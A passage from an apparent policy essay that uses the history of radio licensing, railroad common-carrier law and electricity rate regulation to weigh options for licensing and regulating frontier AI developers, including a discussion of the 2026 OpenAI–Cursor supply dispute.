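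Sanders Brothers was opposing a competitor, and the Commission had not taken away its licence, so the sentence about property explained the ruling but did not decide a claim for compensation. The Federal Circuit still quoted it in 2026, according to the case database Go Syfert, in a suit by the satellite company Ligado against the United States over Ligado's spectrum.

Some judges wanted to give investors more protection. An appeals court opinion reprinted by NAB (1946) accepted that owners had no vested right to renewal, but said the Commission could not destroy their capital by refusing it unless the public interest required such a drastic step. Later that year the Supreme Court upheld the Commission's refusal to renew the licence of WOKO, a station in Albany, New York, that had concealed who owned some of its shares. It did so even though shareholders who had played no part in the deception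 would also lose money.

### Who gained

In 1928 the Commission reassigned nearly every station in the country. It set aside 40 "clear" channels, each for a single powerful station that could broadcast at night over a large part of the country without interference. Most other stations had to share frequencies, keep to limited hours or use low power.

Large commercial stations did best, especially those affiliated with the new national networks, NBC (which RCA had founded) and CBS. The Commission preferred stations with good equipment, long hours and programmes for a general audience, which favoured companies with capital. It regarded stations run by churches, unions or political groups as serving narrower interests. Many colleges gave up broadcasting over the next few years because they could not afford the lawyers, engineers and trips to Washington. The historian Robert McChesney argues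 that the reallocation largely created the commercial system that followed, and that Congress never debated the choice. The network stations' popularity and the Depression also contributed to that system's growth.

Stations rarely lost their licences outright. *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1984) includes two early cases in which the Commission refused to renew one. John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, prescribed his own medicines over the air to listeners he had never examined, and Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher, used his station to attack Catholics, Jews and public officials. Courts upheld both refusals, although Congress had forbidden the Commission to censor programmes. Later losses usually followed serious misconduct, such as lying to the FCC, and in an ordinary year the FCC renewed nearly every licence.

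The law gradually came to match this practice. In 1934 the broadcasters' association was still fighting a proposal to cut the maximum licence term from three years to one (NAB 1934). Congress later raised the maximum in stages, reaching eight years in 1996. That year it also required the FCC to renew the licence of any station that has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse (47 U.S.C. § 309). The FCC may not consider whether another applicant would do better, and it may accept rival applications only after it has refused renewal.

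Licences became valuable as a result, even though the government gave them away. In the 1940s the FCC tried to choose the best buyer whenever an owner sold a station. Congress ended this in 1952, and section 310 of the U.S. Code lets the FCC judge only the buyer the owner has picked. Owners could therefore sell to the highest acceptable bidder and keep the proceeds. Lady Bird Johnson, the wife of the future president, bought a small radio station in Austin, Texas, for $17,500 in 1943. In 1973 the family sold the television station that had grown out of it for about $9 million. Some of that gain came from good management and Austin's growth, but much of it came from holding a licence that competitors could not get.

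Broadcasters thus had almost no legal claim to their frequencies, but in practice they kept them and could sell their businesses at prices that included the frequencies' value. The government could refuse to allow this but seldom did.

### Coase's case for selling frequencies

In his 1959 article *The Federal Communications Commission*, the economist Ronald Coase rejected the usual defence of licensing, that the government has to decide who gets frequencies because they are scarce. He argued that land, labour and steel are scarce too, and people allocate them through prices. In his view, radio fell into chaos in 1926 because nobody owned the frequencies, and land would be in chaos as well if anyone could build on any plot.

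Coase proposed that the government define exactly what a user may do with a frequency, including how much interference it may cause others, then sell these rights and let the owners trade them. If a frequency were worth more to a taxi company than to a broadcaster, the taxi company would buy it, whoever had owned it first. He argued that officials could not make that comparison well because, without prices, they had no good measure of what each use was worth. He also thought it strange for a country with a free press to let a public agency judge broadcasters' programmes.

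Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, defended the existing system in a 1952 reply to Leo Herzel, a law student who had made a similar proposal. Smythe pointed out that police forces, ships and the military also use radio, and he did not think willingness to pay should decide between them and commercial stations. Coase answered that public bodies buy their land and vehicles on the market and could buy frequencies too. He found it harder to answer the objection that advertisers paid for broadcasting, so a station's bid would reflect what audiences were worth to advertisers rather than what listeners wanted to hear. He thought letting stations charge their audiences would help.

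In Red Lion v. FCC (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made stations give airtime to people they had attacked on air. It reasoned that a licensee holds a scarce frequency partly on behalf of the public. On this view, stations received free licences in return for a duty to the public. But the FCC enforced that duty loosely, while the owners kept the whole value of the licence, which weakened the argument.

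The FCC used hearings and then lotteries to choose between applicants before it turned to auctions. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court held that when two applicants wanted the same frequency, both had a right to a hearing. The hearings could take years. In the 1980s Congress let the FCC use lotteries, and speculators entered in large numbers. One group won the mobile telephone licence for Cape Cod and soon resold it for about $41 million.

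Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994, selling ten paging licences for $617 million. The FCC had counted more than $233 billion in winning bids by March 2023, when its authority to hold auctions lapsed. A single auction of mobile frequencies in 2021 accounted for about $81 billion of that. Congress restored the authority in July 2025.

Auctions implemented only part of Coase's proposal. Winning bidders still get a fixed-term licence, sign away any claim to the frequency and need approval to sell the licence. Congress's aims for auctions included recovering part of the spectrum's value for the public and avoiding "unjust enrichment", but it exempted the additional channels it gave existing television stations for digital broadcasting, so those stations paid nothing for them.

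### A licence for frontier AI

An AI licence would need a different justification from a radio licence, because one company's training run does not interfere with another's. The usual argument is the danger to outsiders, for example from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Coase's remedy would work badly here because it requires the people affected to bargain with each other, and the possible victims of an AI accident are too numerous and too hard to identify in advance to do that. In discussing smoke, Coase accepted that regulation might be better where many people are harmed.

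Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed in Senate testimony in May 2023 that a new agency license AI systems above a certain level of capability. A statute creating such licenses could follow the radio rules, which have separate permissions for building and operating a station, and treat training, holding and offering a model as different activities.

| What the licence covers | Nearest radio rule | Possible term | Ground for refusal | Main weakness |
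| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A training run above a set amount of compute | Permit to construct a station | One run, lapsing if it does not start on time | Poor security for the weights, or no adequate plan for testing | Nobody knows what the model can do until training is under way |
| Possession and transfer of the model's weights | Approval of transfers | As long as the holder keeps a copy | The holder or buyer cannot protect the weights | Copies already published cannot be recalled |
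| Deployment, including use inside the company | Licence to operate a station | One year, renewable | Tests find a dangerous capability that the safeguards do not contain | Tests can miss capabilities |

Deployment is the closest match to broadcasting because it is a continuing activity that an agency can stop by ordering a company to switch off a service. The licence should cover internal use, since a developer can run a dangerous model on its own computers for months before any customer sees it. A training permit would allow earlier intervention, but the agency would have to decide with much less evidence. Licensing possession matters most for security, but it would probably prevent companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models, a large loss for researchers and small firms that rely on open models.

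An eight-year term would make little sense for a product that its maker may replace within months, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The ninety-day licences of 1926 are closer to the right length, but a developer could hardly plan a business around them. A one-year term would give investors some security if renewal were presumed for developers that had passed their tests and reported their incidents. Radio's experience is a reason to keep that presumption weak, because renewal will otherwise become automatic.

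The grounds for refusal must be in the statute, because an agency that invented its own conditions would invite the same challenge as in the Zenith case. "Public interest" would probably be specific enough for a court, since the Supreme Court accepted it for radio, but the Brinkley and Shuler cases show that such a broad test lets officials judge what a licensee says. They would have less room to do so if the statute listed only three grounds: named dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards, weak protection of the weights, and false statements to the agency. A competitor's lost sales would not be a ground for refusal, as in Sanders Brothers.

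Congress could also copy the waiver by requiring applicants to give up any claim that earlier training or sales entitle them to continue. That would weaken a demand for compensation if the agency later refused renewal. But radio had been under federal licensing for two decades when Nelson Brothers lost its licence, so the Court could say that investors knew the terms. Companies that trained models before any AI licence existed could argue that they had no such notice. They also made their weights, whereas no broadcaster made its frequency. Both points would help such a company argue that a refusal was a taking.

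### The law in December 2026

None of the main AI laws now in place requires a licence of this kind. The European Union's power to stop a model comes closest. Under its AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model reaches 10^25 computing operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it does not need permission to train the model or put it on the market.

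Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties after a model is released. It can demand documents, test the model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is like being able to revoke a radio licence but not refuse one. The lack of a power to refuse matters most when harm is quick or irreversible, since a recall does not remove copies of the weights that others have already made.

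New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to register with the state, publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban, which the final version dropped, would have provided a ground for refusing a release without a licensing agency. Like the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 places duties on frontier developers without making them wait for a licence.

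At the federal level, the pre-release review in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, as is the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. A stricter bill, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill would not by itself require a model to pass the tests before release, so it falls short of a licence.

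### Whether licences protect incumbents

Many critics of AI licensing think it would mainly help the companies that already lead. When Altman proposed licensing, OpenAI had one of the strongest models and would have been among the easiest applicants to approve. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research group, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of AI because they would rather not compete with open-source models. The history of radio supports this objection. The 1928 reallocation favoured stations with money, Congress later barred the FCC from comparing an incumbent with a challenger, and incumbents received their digital channels free.

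But much of that advantage came from the shortage of frequencies. The FCC could not admit a newcomer to a full band without moving another station, and each licence was valuable because others could not have one. An AI agency would have no such reason to limit the number of licences, so it could approve every developer that met the safety conditions. A licence that any competent applicant can get has little resale value. Congress could also copy the 1927 rule against licensing companies that courts had found to be monopolists, and set the threshold for needing a licence high enough to exempt small companies.

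Testing and security would still cost money, which would matter little to a company spending billions of dollars on compute but could deter a rival just below the threshold from growing past it. The agency would also depend on the leading developers for much of its expertise, and they could press for tests that suit their own methods. Public funding for testing and a requirement that the agency justify refusals, which applicants could challenge in court, would reduce both problems. Developers that publish their weights would remain at a disadvantage because they cannot promise to switch a model off.

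## Railroads as common carriers

A licensed AI developer could still turn customers away or give one customer better terms than that customer's rivals. American railroad companies had much the same freedom in practice for most of the nineteenth century. Private investors financed most of the track, helped by public land grants and the legal power to make unwilling landowners sell a route. Railroads were common carriers, which judges had long required to take anyone's goods at a reasonable price. But a farmer with a few carloads of wheat could seldom afford to sue.

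### Rebates and short hauls

A railroad had to maintain its track and pay interest on its debts no matter how few trains it ran. A large shipper that promised steady traffic and could move it to a competing line could therefore demand a discount. Railroads often gave the discount as a secret rebate, returning part of the published charge after the goods had moved.

Secret rebates hurt the shippers who didn't get them. Suppose two refiners send kerosene to the same city, where it sells for $5.00 a barrel. The large refiner ships 100,000 barrels a month and the small one 10,000. The railroad secretly returns 30 cents a barrel to the large refiner, which cuts its price to $4.75. The small refiner has to match that price without a rebate.

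| Per barrel | Both refiners before the rebate | Large refiner after | Small refiner after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling price | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.75 |
| Cost of production | $3.80 | $3.80 | $3.80 |
| Freight, less any rebate | $1.00 | $0.70 | $1.00 |
| Profit or loss | $0.20 | $0.25 | –$0.05 |

The large refiner now earns $25,000 a month instead of $20,000, although it charges less. The small one, whose plant is just as efficient, loses money on every barrel. Once the small refiner closes or sells out, the large one can raise the price back to $5.00 and earn 50 cents on each of 110,000 barrels, or $55,000 a month.

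Some shippers collected a payment, known as a drawback, on their competitors' freight. In 1885 an Ohio railroad charged George Rice, a small refiner, 35 cents a barrel to carry his oil. It charged Standard Oil 10 cents a barrel and gave Standard 25 of the 35 cents Rice paid. A federal judge dismissed the official running the railroad for its creditors.

Small towns had a similar complaint. Several railroads or shipping lines usually competed for traffic between large cities, while a town along the way might have only one railroad. In a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1900, railroads charged 28 cents to carry a hundred pounds of hay from Memphis to Summerville, South Carolina, but only 19 cents to carry it through Summerville to Charleston, a port some twenty miles farther on. The railroads set the Summerville price by adding nine cents to the Charleston price for a return trip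 to Summerville, even though the hay never went to Charleston.

### The Act of 1887 and the courts

Several states passed laws against these practices, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate traffic that crossed its borders. Congress passed the *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* a few months later and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to administer it. According to the National Archives, the Commission became the model for many later regulatory agencies. The railroads kept their property and their profits, but they took on these duties:

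- All charges had to be "reasonable and just", a phrase that Congress did not define, as Milestone Documents' *Interstate Commerce Act* points out.
- A railroad could not charge one customer more than another for a like service under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions".
- It could not give any person, company, place or kind of traffic an undue preference.
- It could not charge more for a short haul than for a longer one that included it, if the circumstances were substantially similar.
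- It had to publish its rates, file them with the Commission, charge exactly those rates and give ten days' notice of an increase.

Congress also banned pools, in which competing railroads agreed to divide traffic or revenue. This worked against the other bans, because railroads that could no longer divide traffic had more reason to compete for it with secret discounts.

Rebates were hard to prove because the railroad and the favoured shipper both wanted to hide them. Charles Counselman, a Chicago grain dealer, refused to tell a grand jury whether he had paid less than the published rate, and in 1892 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected his silence. Congress had to pass a new immunity law before prosecutors could compel such testimony. If a railroad ignored one of the Commission's orders, the Commission had to sue to enforce it, and judges often reconsidered the facts from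 the start.

Two Supreme Court rulings in 1897 took away most of the Commission's remaining power. In the first case, the Commission had ordered lower rates from Cincinnati and Chicago to several southern towns after Cincinnati's Chamber of Commerce complained. The Court held that Congress had given the Commission no power to set future rates. The Commission could condemn a rate as unreasonable, but the railroad could then replace it with a slightly lower one, and the customer had to start the complaint process again.

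The second case, *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway*, concerned the town of Troy, Alabama, which paid more for some freight than Montgomery did, although Montgomery was further away. The Court held that competition at the more distant place could make the circumstances "substantially dissimilar". Railroads had generally set low long-haul rates because of competition, so the exception covered most of the cases Congress had wanted to stop. Gordon concludes in *Long Haul-Short Haul Rate Discrimination* that the ruling effectively nullified the provision. Justice Harlan wrote in dissent that the Commission had lost the power "to do anything of an effective character". The Commission won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

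### The Elkins and Hepburn Acts

Powerful shippers were forcing railroads to pay rebates, and many railroads came to want a stronger law against them. With the railroads' support, Congress passed the Elkins Act in 1903. Until then, a prosecutor generally had to show that the railroad had charged somebody else more for a like service. *The Interstate Commerce Act*, Fetter's annotated text of the law, explains that a single shipment below the published rate was now enough. Congress also made the railroad company itself liable, as well as any shipper who knowingly took a rebate. In 1907 a judge fined a Standard Oil subsidiary $29 million under the Act, but an appeals court overturned the fine a year later.

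Shippers found other ways to pay less. Some understated the weight of their goods, and others owned the freight cars or a short stretch of track and charged the railroad a high fee for using them. Parsons (1906) describes such methods in a chapter of his book on railroad favouritism.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 dealt with the weakness the Supreme Court had found in the Commission's powers over rates. After a complaint and a hearing, the Commission could now replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum rate. A railroad had to obey within a set time or persuade a court to stop the order, so it no longer gained from delay. In 1910 Congress also deleted the words about similar circumstances from the rule on short hauls. The main duties of 1887 thus took nearly two decades to become enforceable, although their wording had changed little.

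### Railroads that sold coal

Some railroads competed with their own customers. A few railroads carried most of the anthracite, or hard coal, out of eastern Pennsylvania and also owned most of the mines. A high freight rate was a cost to an independent mine, but a railroad shipping its own coal paid that rate to itself. Equal rates did not help the independent mines, because a railroad could charge everyone the same rate and still set it too high for anyone else to make a profit.

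The Hepburn Act's commodities clause was meant to end this. From May 1908, a railroad could not carry across state lines anything it had mined, made or owned, except timber, wood products and supplies for its own use.

Court rulings helped the coal railroads avoid the clause. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railroad did not own coal merely because it owned shares in the company that mined it, and that a railroad could carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before shipment. The Lackawanna railroad promptly had its shareholders set up a separate coal company, sold it the coal at the mine, and continued to carry the coal. The Court rejected that arrangement in 1915, and in 1920 it ordered another coal railroad, the Reading, to separate from its mines, largely on antitrust grounds. But in 1936 it let a railroad owned by U.S. Steel keep carrying the steel company's products.

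Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, use the clause as a model for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe it as a ban on railroads carrying the goods of any company in which they had a stake. That is close to what its sponsors wanted, but the Court's 1909 reading was much narrower. They also argue that separating two businesses is easier to enforce than a duty of equal treatment, because a company is either in the forbidden business or it isn't, but judges spent more than ten years on that question in the coal cases.

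### What regulation and its removal did

Average rates reveal little about the effects of the early Acts because they don't show whether small shippers got fairer treatment, which was the main purpose of the law. Railroads' average revenue for carrying a ton of freight one mile fell from about 0.94 cents in 1890 to 0.73 cents in 1900, while the Commission had little power. It was about 0.75 cents in 1910, after Congress had strengthened the Commission.

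The evidence about investment is better, though historians dispute it. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the Commission deprived the railroads of capital by refusing rate increases after 1906, when costs were rising and traffic was outgrowing the network. The federal government began operating the railroads during the First World War. By the 1970s trucks had taken much of the most profitable freight, railroads earned about 2% on their investment, and several large ones were bankrupt. The Commission still controlled railroad rates and could stop companies from closing unprofitable lines.

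Congress reversed much of this in the Staggers Rail Act of 1980. Railroads could set most rates freely, close lines more easily and sign confidential contracts with individual shippers. These contracts again allowed secret prices for large customers, which Congress had once needed sixteen years to ban successfully. The Commission could review a rate only if the railroad faced no effective competition for the traffic and charged well above its variable cost. Railroads still had to serve anyone who made a reasonable request.

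Douglas Caves, Laurits Christensen and Joseph Swanson (1981) compared American railroads before the Staggers Act with Canadian ones, which used similar equipment but had been largely free to set rates since 1967, and found that productivity grew much faster in Canada. Clifford Winston and colleagues at the Brookings Institution used estimates of how much shippers valued price, speed and reliability to calculate what freight customers in 1977 would have gained from deregulation. In a 1993 survey, Winston put the annual gains at $7 billion to $10 billion for rail shippers and about $3 billion for the railroads, in 1990 dollars.

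John Bitzan and Theodore Keeler (2003) modeled statistically how the large railroads' costs depended on traffic, wages and other inputs. They found that running trains without cabooses and the crews who rode in them cut costs by 5% to 8% in 1997. The railroads had negotiated much of that change with the unions. It was not a direct result of the Act, though it might have come more slowly without deregulation. The railroads' trade association says its members have invested more than $700 billion of their own money since 1980.

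Not every shipper gained. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied a large sample of shipping records and found that rates had generally fallen since 1985, but that the share of freight paying more than three times its variable cost had risen from about 4% to 6%. Most of this freight belonged to shippers with no other way to move it. The studies therefore support removing price control much more where customers have alternatives than where they have none.

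### Equal access and separation for AI

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They argue that a few companies dominate the lower layers and can favour their own products in the layers above, and that rules made in advance would work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. Their main proposal for separation covers cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead. A cloud company would have to sell computing power to any customer, as a utility sells electricity, and could not favour its own AI business.

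Such a rule could fail the way the commodities clause did. Cloud companies have large shareholdings in the developers that rent their computers, as Amazon has in Anthropic. A rule that covered only AI businesses that cloud companies own outright would leave the same gap as in 1909, so Congress would have to decide which shareholdings and long-term computing contracts count.

For models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest equal access rather than separation. A ban on competing with one's customers would be far more disruptive in that industry. ChatGPT competes with every chatbot that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would have to give up either its best-known product or a large part of its sales to software companies.

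Publishing their terms would be the easiest duty for AI developers to adopt, because they already do part of it. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's posted price for GPT-6.2 Sol on 1 December 2026 as $2 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $10 per million received. OpenAI also gives customers about six months' notice before it retires a widely available model. But the terms of its custom contracts with large partners are private, much as railroads before 1903 posted prices but made unpublished exceptions.

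Equal access would also need a rule for shortages, since developers often have less computing power than they could use. Railroads faced the same problem with coal cars. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made the Illinois Central count the cars carrying its own fuel when it divided scarce cars among the mines. A similar rule for AI would have to set how much compute a developer may keep for research and its own products. That is an intrusive decision for a regulator to make, because those uses take most of the compute at some developers, such as Anthropic.

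The law professors' third tool is interoperability, meaning rules that make competing services work together. They propose a common interface that would let an application switch from one developer's model to another's. They cite telephone companies, which had to connect their networks and, later, let customers keep their numbers.

Telephone history also includes a weaker version. In the Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913, AT&T avoided an antitrust suit by promising to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independent companies use its long-distance lines for a fee. It did not promise to connect its local networks with those of local competitors. It could still buy companies that did not compete with it, and in 1921 Congress allowed mergers of competing ones with the Commission's approval. AT&T dominated American telephone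 service until the 1980s. The independents benefited from the bargain, but AT&T had chosen which parts of its business to open.

The case for such duties depends on how few alternatives customers have. Sitaraman returned to the subject in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat the American leaders with what he called "a fraction of the resources". If newcomers can do that regularly, models are less like a town's only railroad and more like the trucks that later competed with it, but cloud computing would still be expensive to enter.

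### The Cursor case

Cursor is a popular program for writing software with AI. It offers models from several developers, most of which sell their own coding tools. These tools include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Jules (Fortune, 2026). On 14 August 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock.

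Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of Musk's companies as the reason. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that the violation was distillation, meaning that xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner.

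Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Developers could have kept using them in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. OpenAI was withdrawing a negotiated contract but still selling to individual users on published terms. In 1880, small shippers could not count on getting such terms from railroads.

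No law obliged OpenAI to keep supplying models to Cursor. European rules let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that they don't protect customers whose provider ends the service. It is also unclear whether the rules cover access to models.

Under duties like those imposed on railroads in 1887, OpenAI would have had to show that Cursor's circumstances differed from those of other coding tools. It had a reasonable argument, because SpaceX, a competitor with a record of distillation, now owned Cursor. But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything, and it stood to gain from the withdrawal, which the consultancy IDC (2026) judged to have strengthened Codex. A regulator would probably have preferred conditions, such as an audit of how SpaceX used the output, to a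 refusal.

The companies ended up with something similar. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the program, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. The deal includes stronger protections for the models and their outputs, and neither company disclosed its financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*). OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*) but did not explain what that progress was.

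Cursor therefore never lost OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI had no duty to serve it. Clubic relays some of TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses about why: OpenAI wanted revenue before its public share offering, and SpaceX may have hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Anthropic, which had promised to keep supplying Cursor throughout, already pays SpaceX a reported $1.25 billion a month for computing. A coding company without data centres or a $60 billion owner could not have offered either supplier much in return. Because the protections are private, such a company also cannot find out how to get Astra on the same terms.

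### Serving all comers and restricting dangerous capabilities

In August, OpenAI gave a second reason, which was that it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, a model whose development it had slowed over cybersecurity concerns. A duty to serve everyone seems to conflict directly with that accountability, because a developer with such a duty cannot keep criminals from getting a model that is good at breaking into computers.

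Railroads have carried dangerous goods under a duty to serve for more than a century. Congress gave the Commission power over the transport of explosives in 1908, and railroads had to carry them if the shipper followed the rules on packing and labelling. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld an order that railroads carry spent nuclear fuel. In 2009 the Surface Transportation Board, the Commission's successor, ruled that Union Pacific could not refuse to quote rates for chlorine, a gas that can kill people if a tank car leaks, on the grounds that the customers had closer suppliers. In each case a public body decided what was safe enough, and the railroad could not substitute its own judgment.

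That division of work would suit AI, but a chlorine shipper doesn't want the tank to leak, whereas some customers for a powerful AI model would want to use it to do harm. Safety rules would therefore have to cover who the customer is as well as how the developer delivers the service. The 1887 Act allowed for such distinctions between customers in principle, since it required equal treatment only in similar circumstances.

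1. Anyone may buy the ordinary version of a model, with its dangerous capabilities blocked, at the published price. Refusing a harmful request from every customer alike is not discrimination.
2. Anyone who meets published conditions may buy access to the restricted capabilities on equal terms. For cyber capabilities, these might include a verified identity, a legitimate defensive purpose and adequate security.
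3. The developer may suspend a customer immediately if it has evidence of misuse, but must give its reasons to an agency within days, and the agency decides whether the suspension stands.
4. The developer's own product teams must meet the same conditions before they use the restricted capabilities.

A case like Cursor's would be decided under the third rule. OpenAI could have withheld Astra while the agency examined the evidence of distillation, but it could not have kept withholding it out of general distrust. OpenAI supplied Astra in December, which suggests that conditions could meet its concerns. Those conditions may not have been technically possible in August, so an agency would need to be able to allow a temporary refusal.

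The obvious weakness is the word "dangerous". Railroads used an exception for dissimilar circumstances to escape the rule on short hauls, and a developer could do the same by finding safety problems mainly in its competitors. An agency could limit this by publishing how often each developer refuses applicants and how many of those applicants compete with it. Impostors could also learn what to fake from published conditions, so the agency would have to keep some of its checks secret. A rejected applicant would then have trouble challenging a test it could not see.

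The law would also need to settle liability. A developer that chooses its customers can fairly be held liable for choosing badly. If the law requires it to serve any applicant the agency has approved, it will want protection from claims over what that customer does, as reactor operators wanted protection from liability in 1957. Congress could limit the protection to developers that followed the conditions and reported misuse promptly, so that they still had a reason to monitor the customers they had to accept.

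## Electricity and the regulated rate of return

A railroad could treat every shipper equally and still overcharge all of them. In the 1870s several American states therefore began to limit prices, first for railroads and grain warehouses and later, most thoroughly, for electricity. Investors still owned the power plants, but public officials decided how much they could earn from them.

### Grain elevators and the public interest

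The Supreme Court accepted price control in a case about grain. Farmers in seven or eight western states sent their crops through Chicago, where warehouses called elevators stored the grain and loaded it onto ships and trains. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators and agreed on their prices each year. In 1871 Illinois required elevator owners to get a licence and capped the charge for the first thirty days of storage at two cents a bushel. Munn & Scott, a firm that had built its elevator with its own money in 1862, had no licence and charged more than the cap, and a court fined it $100.

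The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* on 1 March 1877, by seven votes to two (Oxford University Press). Chief Justice Waite relied on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge who had written that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Waite reasoned that owners who put property to a use that matters to the whole community must accept public control of that use. The elevators qualified because the region's grain had to pass through them and their owners might hold a "virtual" monopoly. Munn & Scott had invested nine years before the law existed, but this gave the firm no right to set its own price.

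Waite let owners avoid regulation only by no longer serving the public. An AI developer could do that more easily than a warehouse owner could, by taking its best model off the market and using it only inside the company. Later laws restricted this option. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, for example, a gas company needed a federal commission's approval to abandon a service. The Court also stopped treating businesses "affected with a public interest" as a closed category in 1934, when it upheld New York's control of milk prices. Congress would therefore not have to show that an AI model resembles a grain elevator before regulating its price.

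### The bargain of 1907

Electricity companies first operated under franchises, which were city permits to run wires along the streets. According to the law-journal survey *Commission Regulation of Public Utilities*, officials treated a franchise as a private contract and gave little thought to keeping the power to regulate the companies later. Some cities let several companies compete, although two sets of wires cost nearly twice as much as one and each served fewer customers.

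Relations worsened after the depression of 1893. Ranney's *Taming the jungle of public utilities* describes how Henry Clay Payne, who ran Milwaukee's streetcar and lighting company, raised fares in 1894, fought the city council over taxes and broke a strike two years later. Payne and other executives eventually supported state regulation because the cities might treat them worse. Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago's leading electricity company, had argued for state commissions before his industry's trade association in 1898. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence* describes him as a key figure in the campaign.

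Wisconsin was one of the first states to regulate utilities. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter 499* (1907) defined a public utility as any company or town that supplied heat, light, water, power or telephone service to the public. Each utility had to provide "reasonably adequate" service at "reasonable and just" charges, and publish its charges. The state's railroad commission set the form of each utility's accounts and its depreciation rates, and valued all its property "actually used and useful" to the public.

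In return, utilities that accepted the new system received certificates that usually gave them a local monopoly. Ranney explains that legislators made the system optional because they feared that companies would claim a loss of property without due process. Almost all the companies joined, and he describes them as trading possible large profits for security. That security was limited because the Wisconsin Legislature also provided that a company operating under a new permit consented in advance to being bought by its city, on terms the commission would set. By around 1920, almost every state regulated its electricity companies.

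### The formula

State commissions came to calculate prices with one formula:

**required revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)**

Depreciation is the part of the investment that wears out or becomes obsolete during the year. The rate base is the value of the capital still invested, and the allowed return is the percentage that lenders and shareholders may earn on it. For example, a hypothetical power plant might cost $1 billion and be expected to last 40 years.

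1. Fuel, staff, maintenance and taxes cost $120 million a year.
2. Depreciation is $1 billion divided by 40, or $25 million a year.
3. The company borrowed half the money at 5% and raised the other half from shareholders, for whom the commission allows 11%. The average is 8%, which on $1 billion comes to $80 million.
4. Required revenue is $225 million. If the plant sells 3 billion kilowatt-hours, the price is 7.5 cents each.

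By the twenty-first year customers have repaid half the investment, so the return falls to $40 million and the price to about 6.2 cents if nothing else changes. Over the plant's whole life customers repay the $1 billion and pay another $1.64 billion in returns. The commission allows the company to earn these returns but does not guarantee them. If sales fall to 2.8 billion kilowatt-hours and costs stay the same, the company is $15 million short, and shareholders bear the loss until the commission sets a new price.

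### What investors may claim

A commission could use this formula to set prices so low that investors got nothing. The Supreme Court addressed that danger in 1898, in a case about an 1893 Nebraska law that cut local railroad freight rates by an average of 29.5%. *Smyth v. Ames*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints the calculation that decided the case. Local freight that had brought in $100 for the Burlington railroad would bring in $70.50 under the new law but cost $76.24 to carry. The Court did not let the state justify that loss with the railroad's profits on interstate traffic.

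Justice Harlan held that a company could claim "a fair return upon the value" of the property it used for the public, and that the public need not pay more than the service was reasonably worth. To determine that value, he told judges to consider the original cost, the present cost of building the same thing, the market price of the company's shares and bonds, and its likely earnings under the new rates, among other things, but he did not say how much weight to give each. Share prices and earnings depend on the rates, so the method was partly circular. When construction costs rose in the following decades, utilities argued for using the present cost, which gave them a rate base higher than what they had spent.

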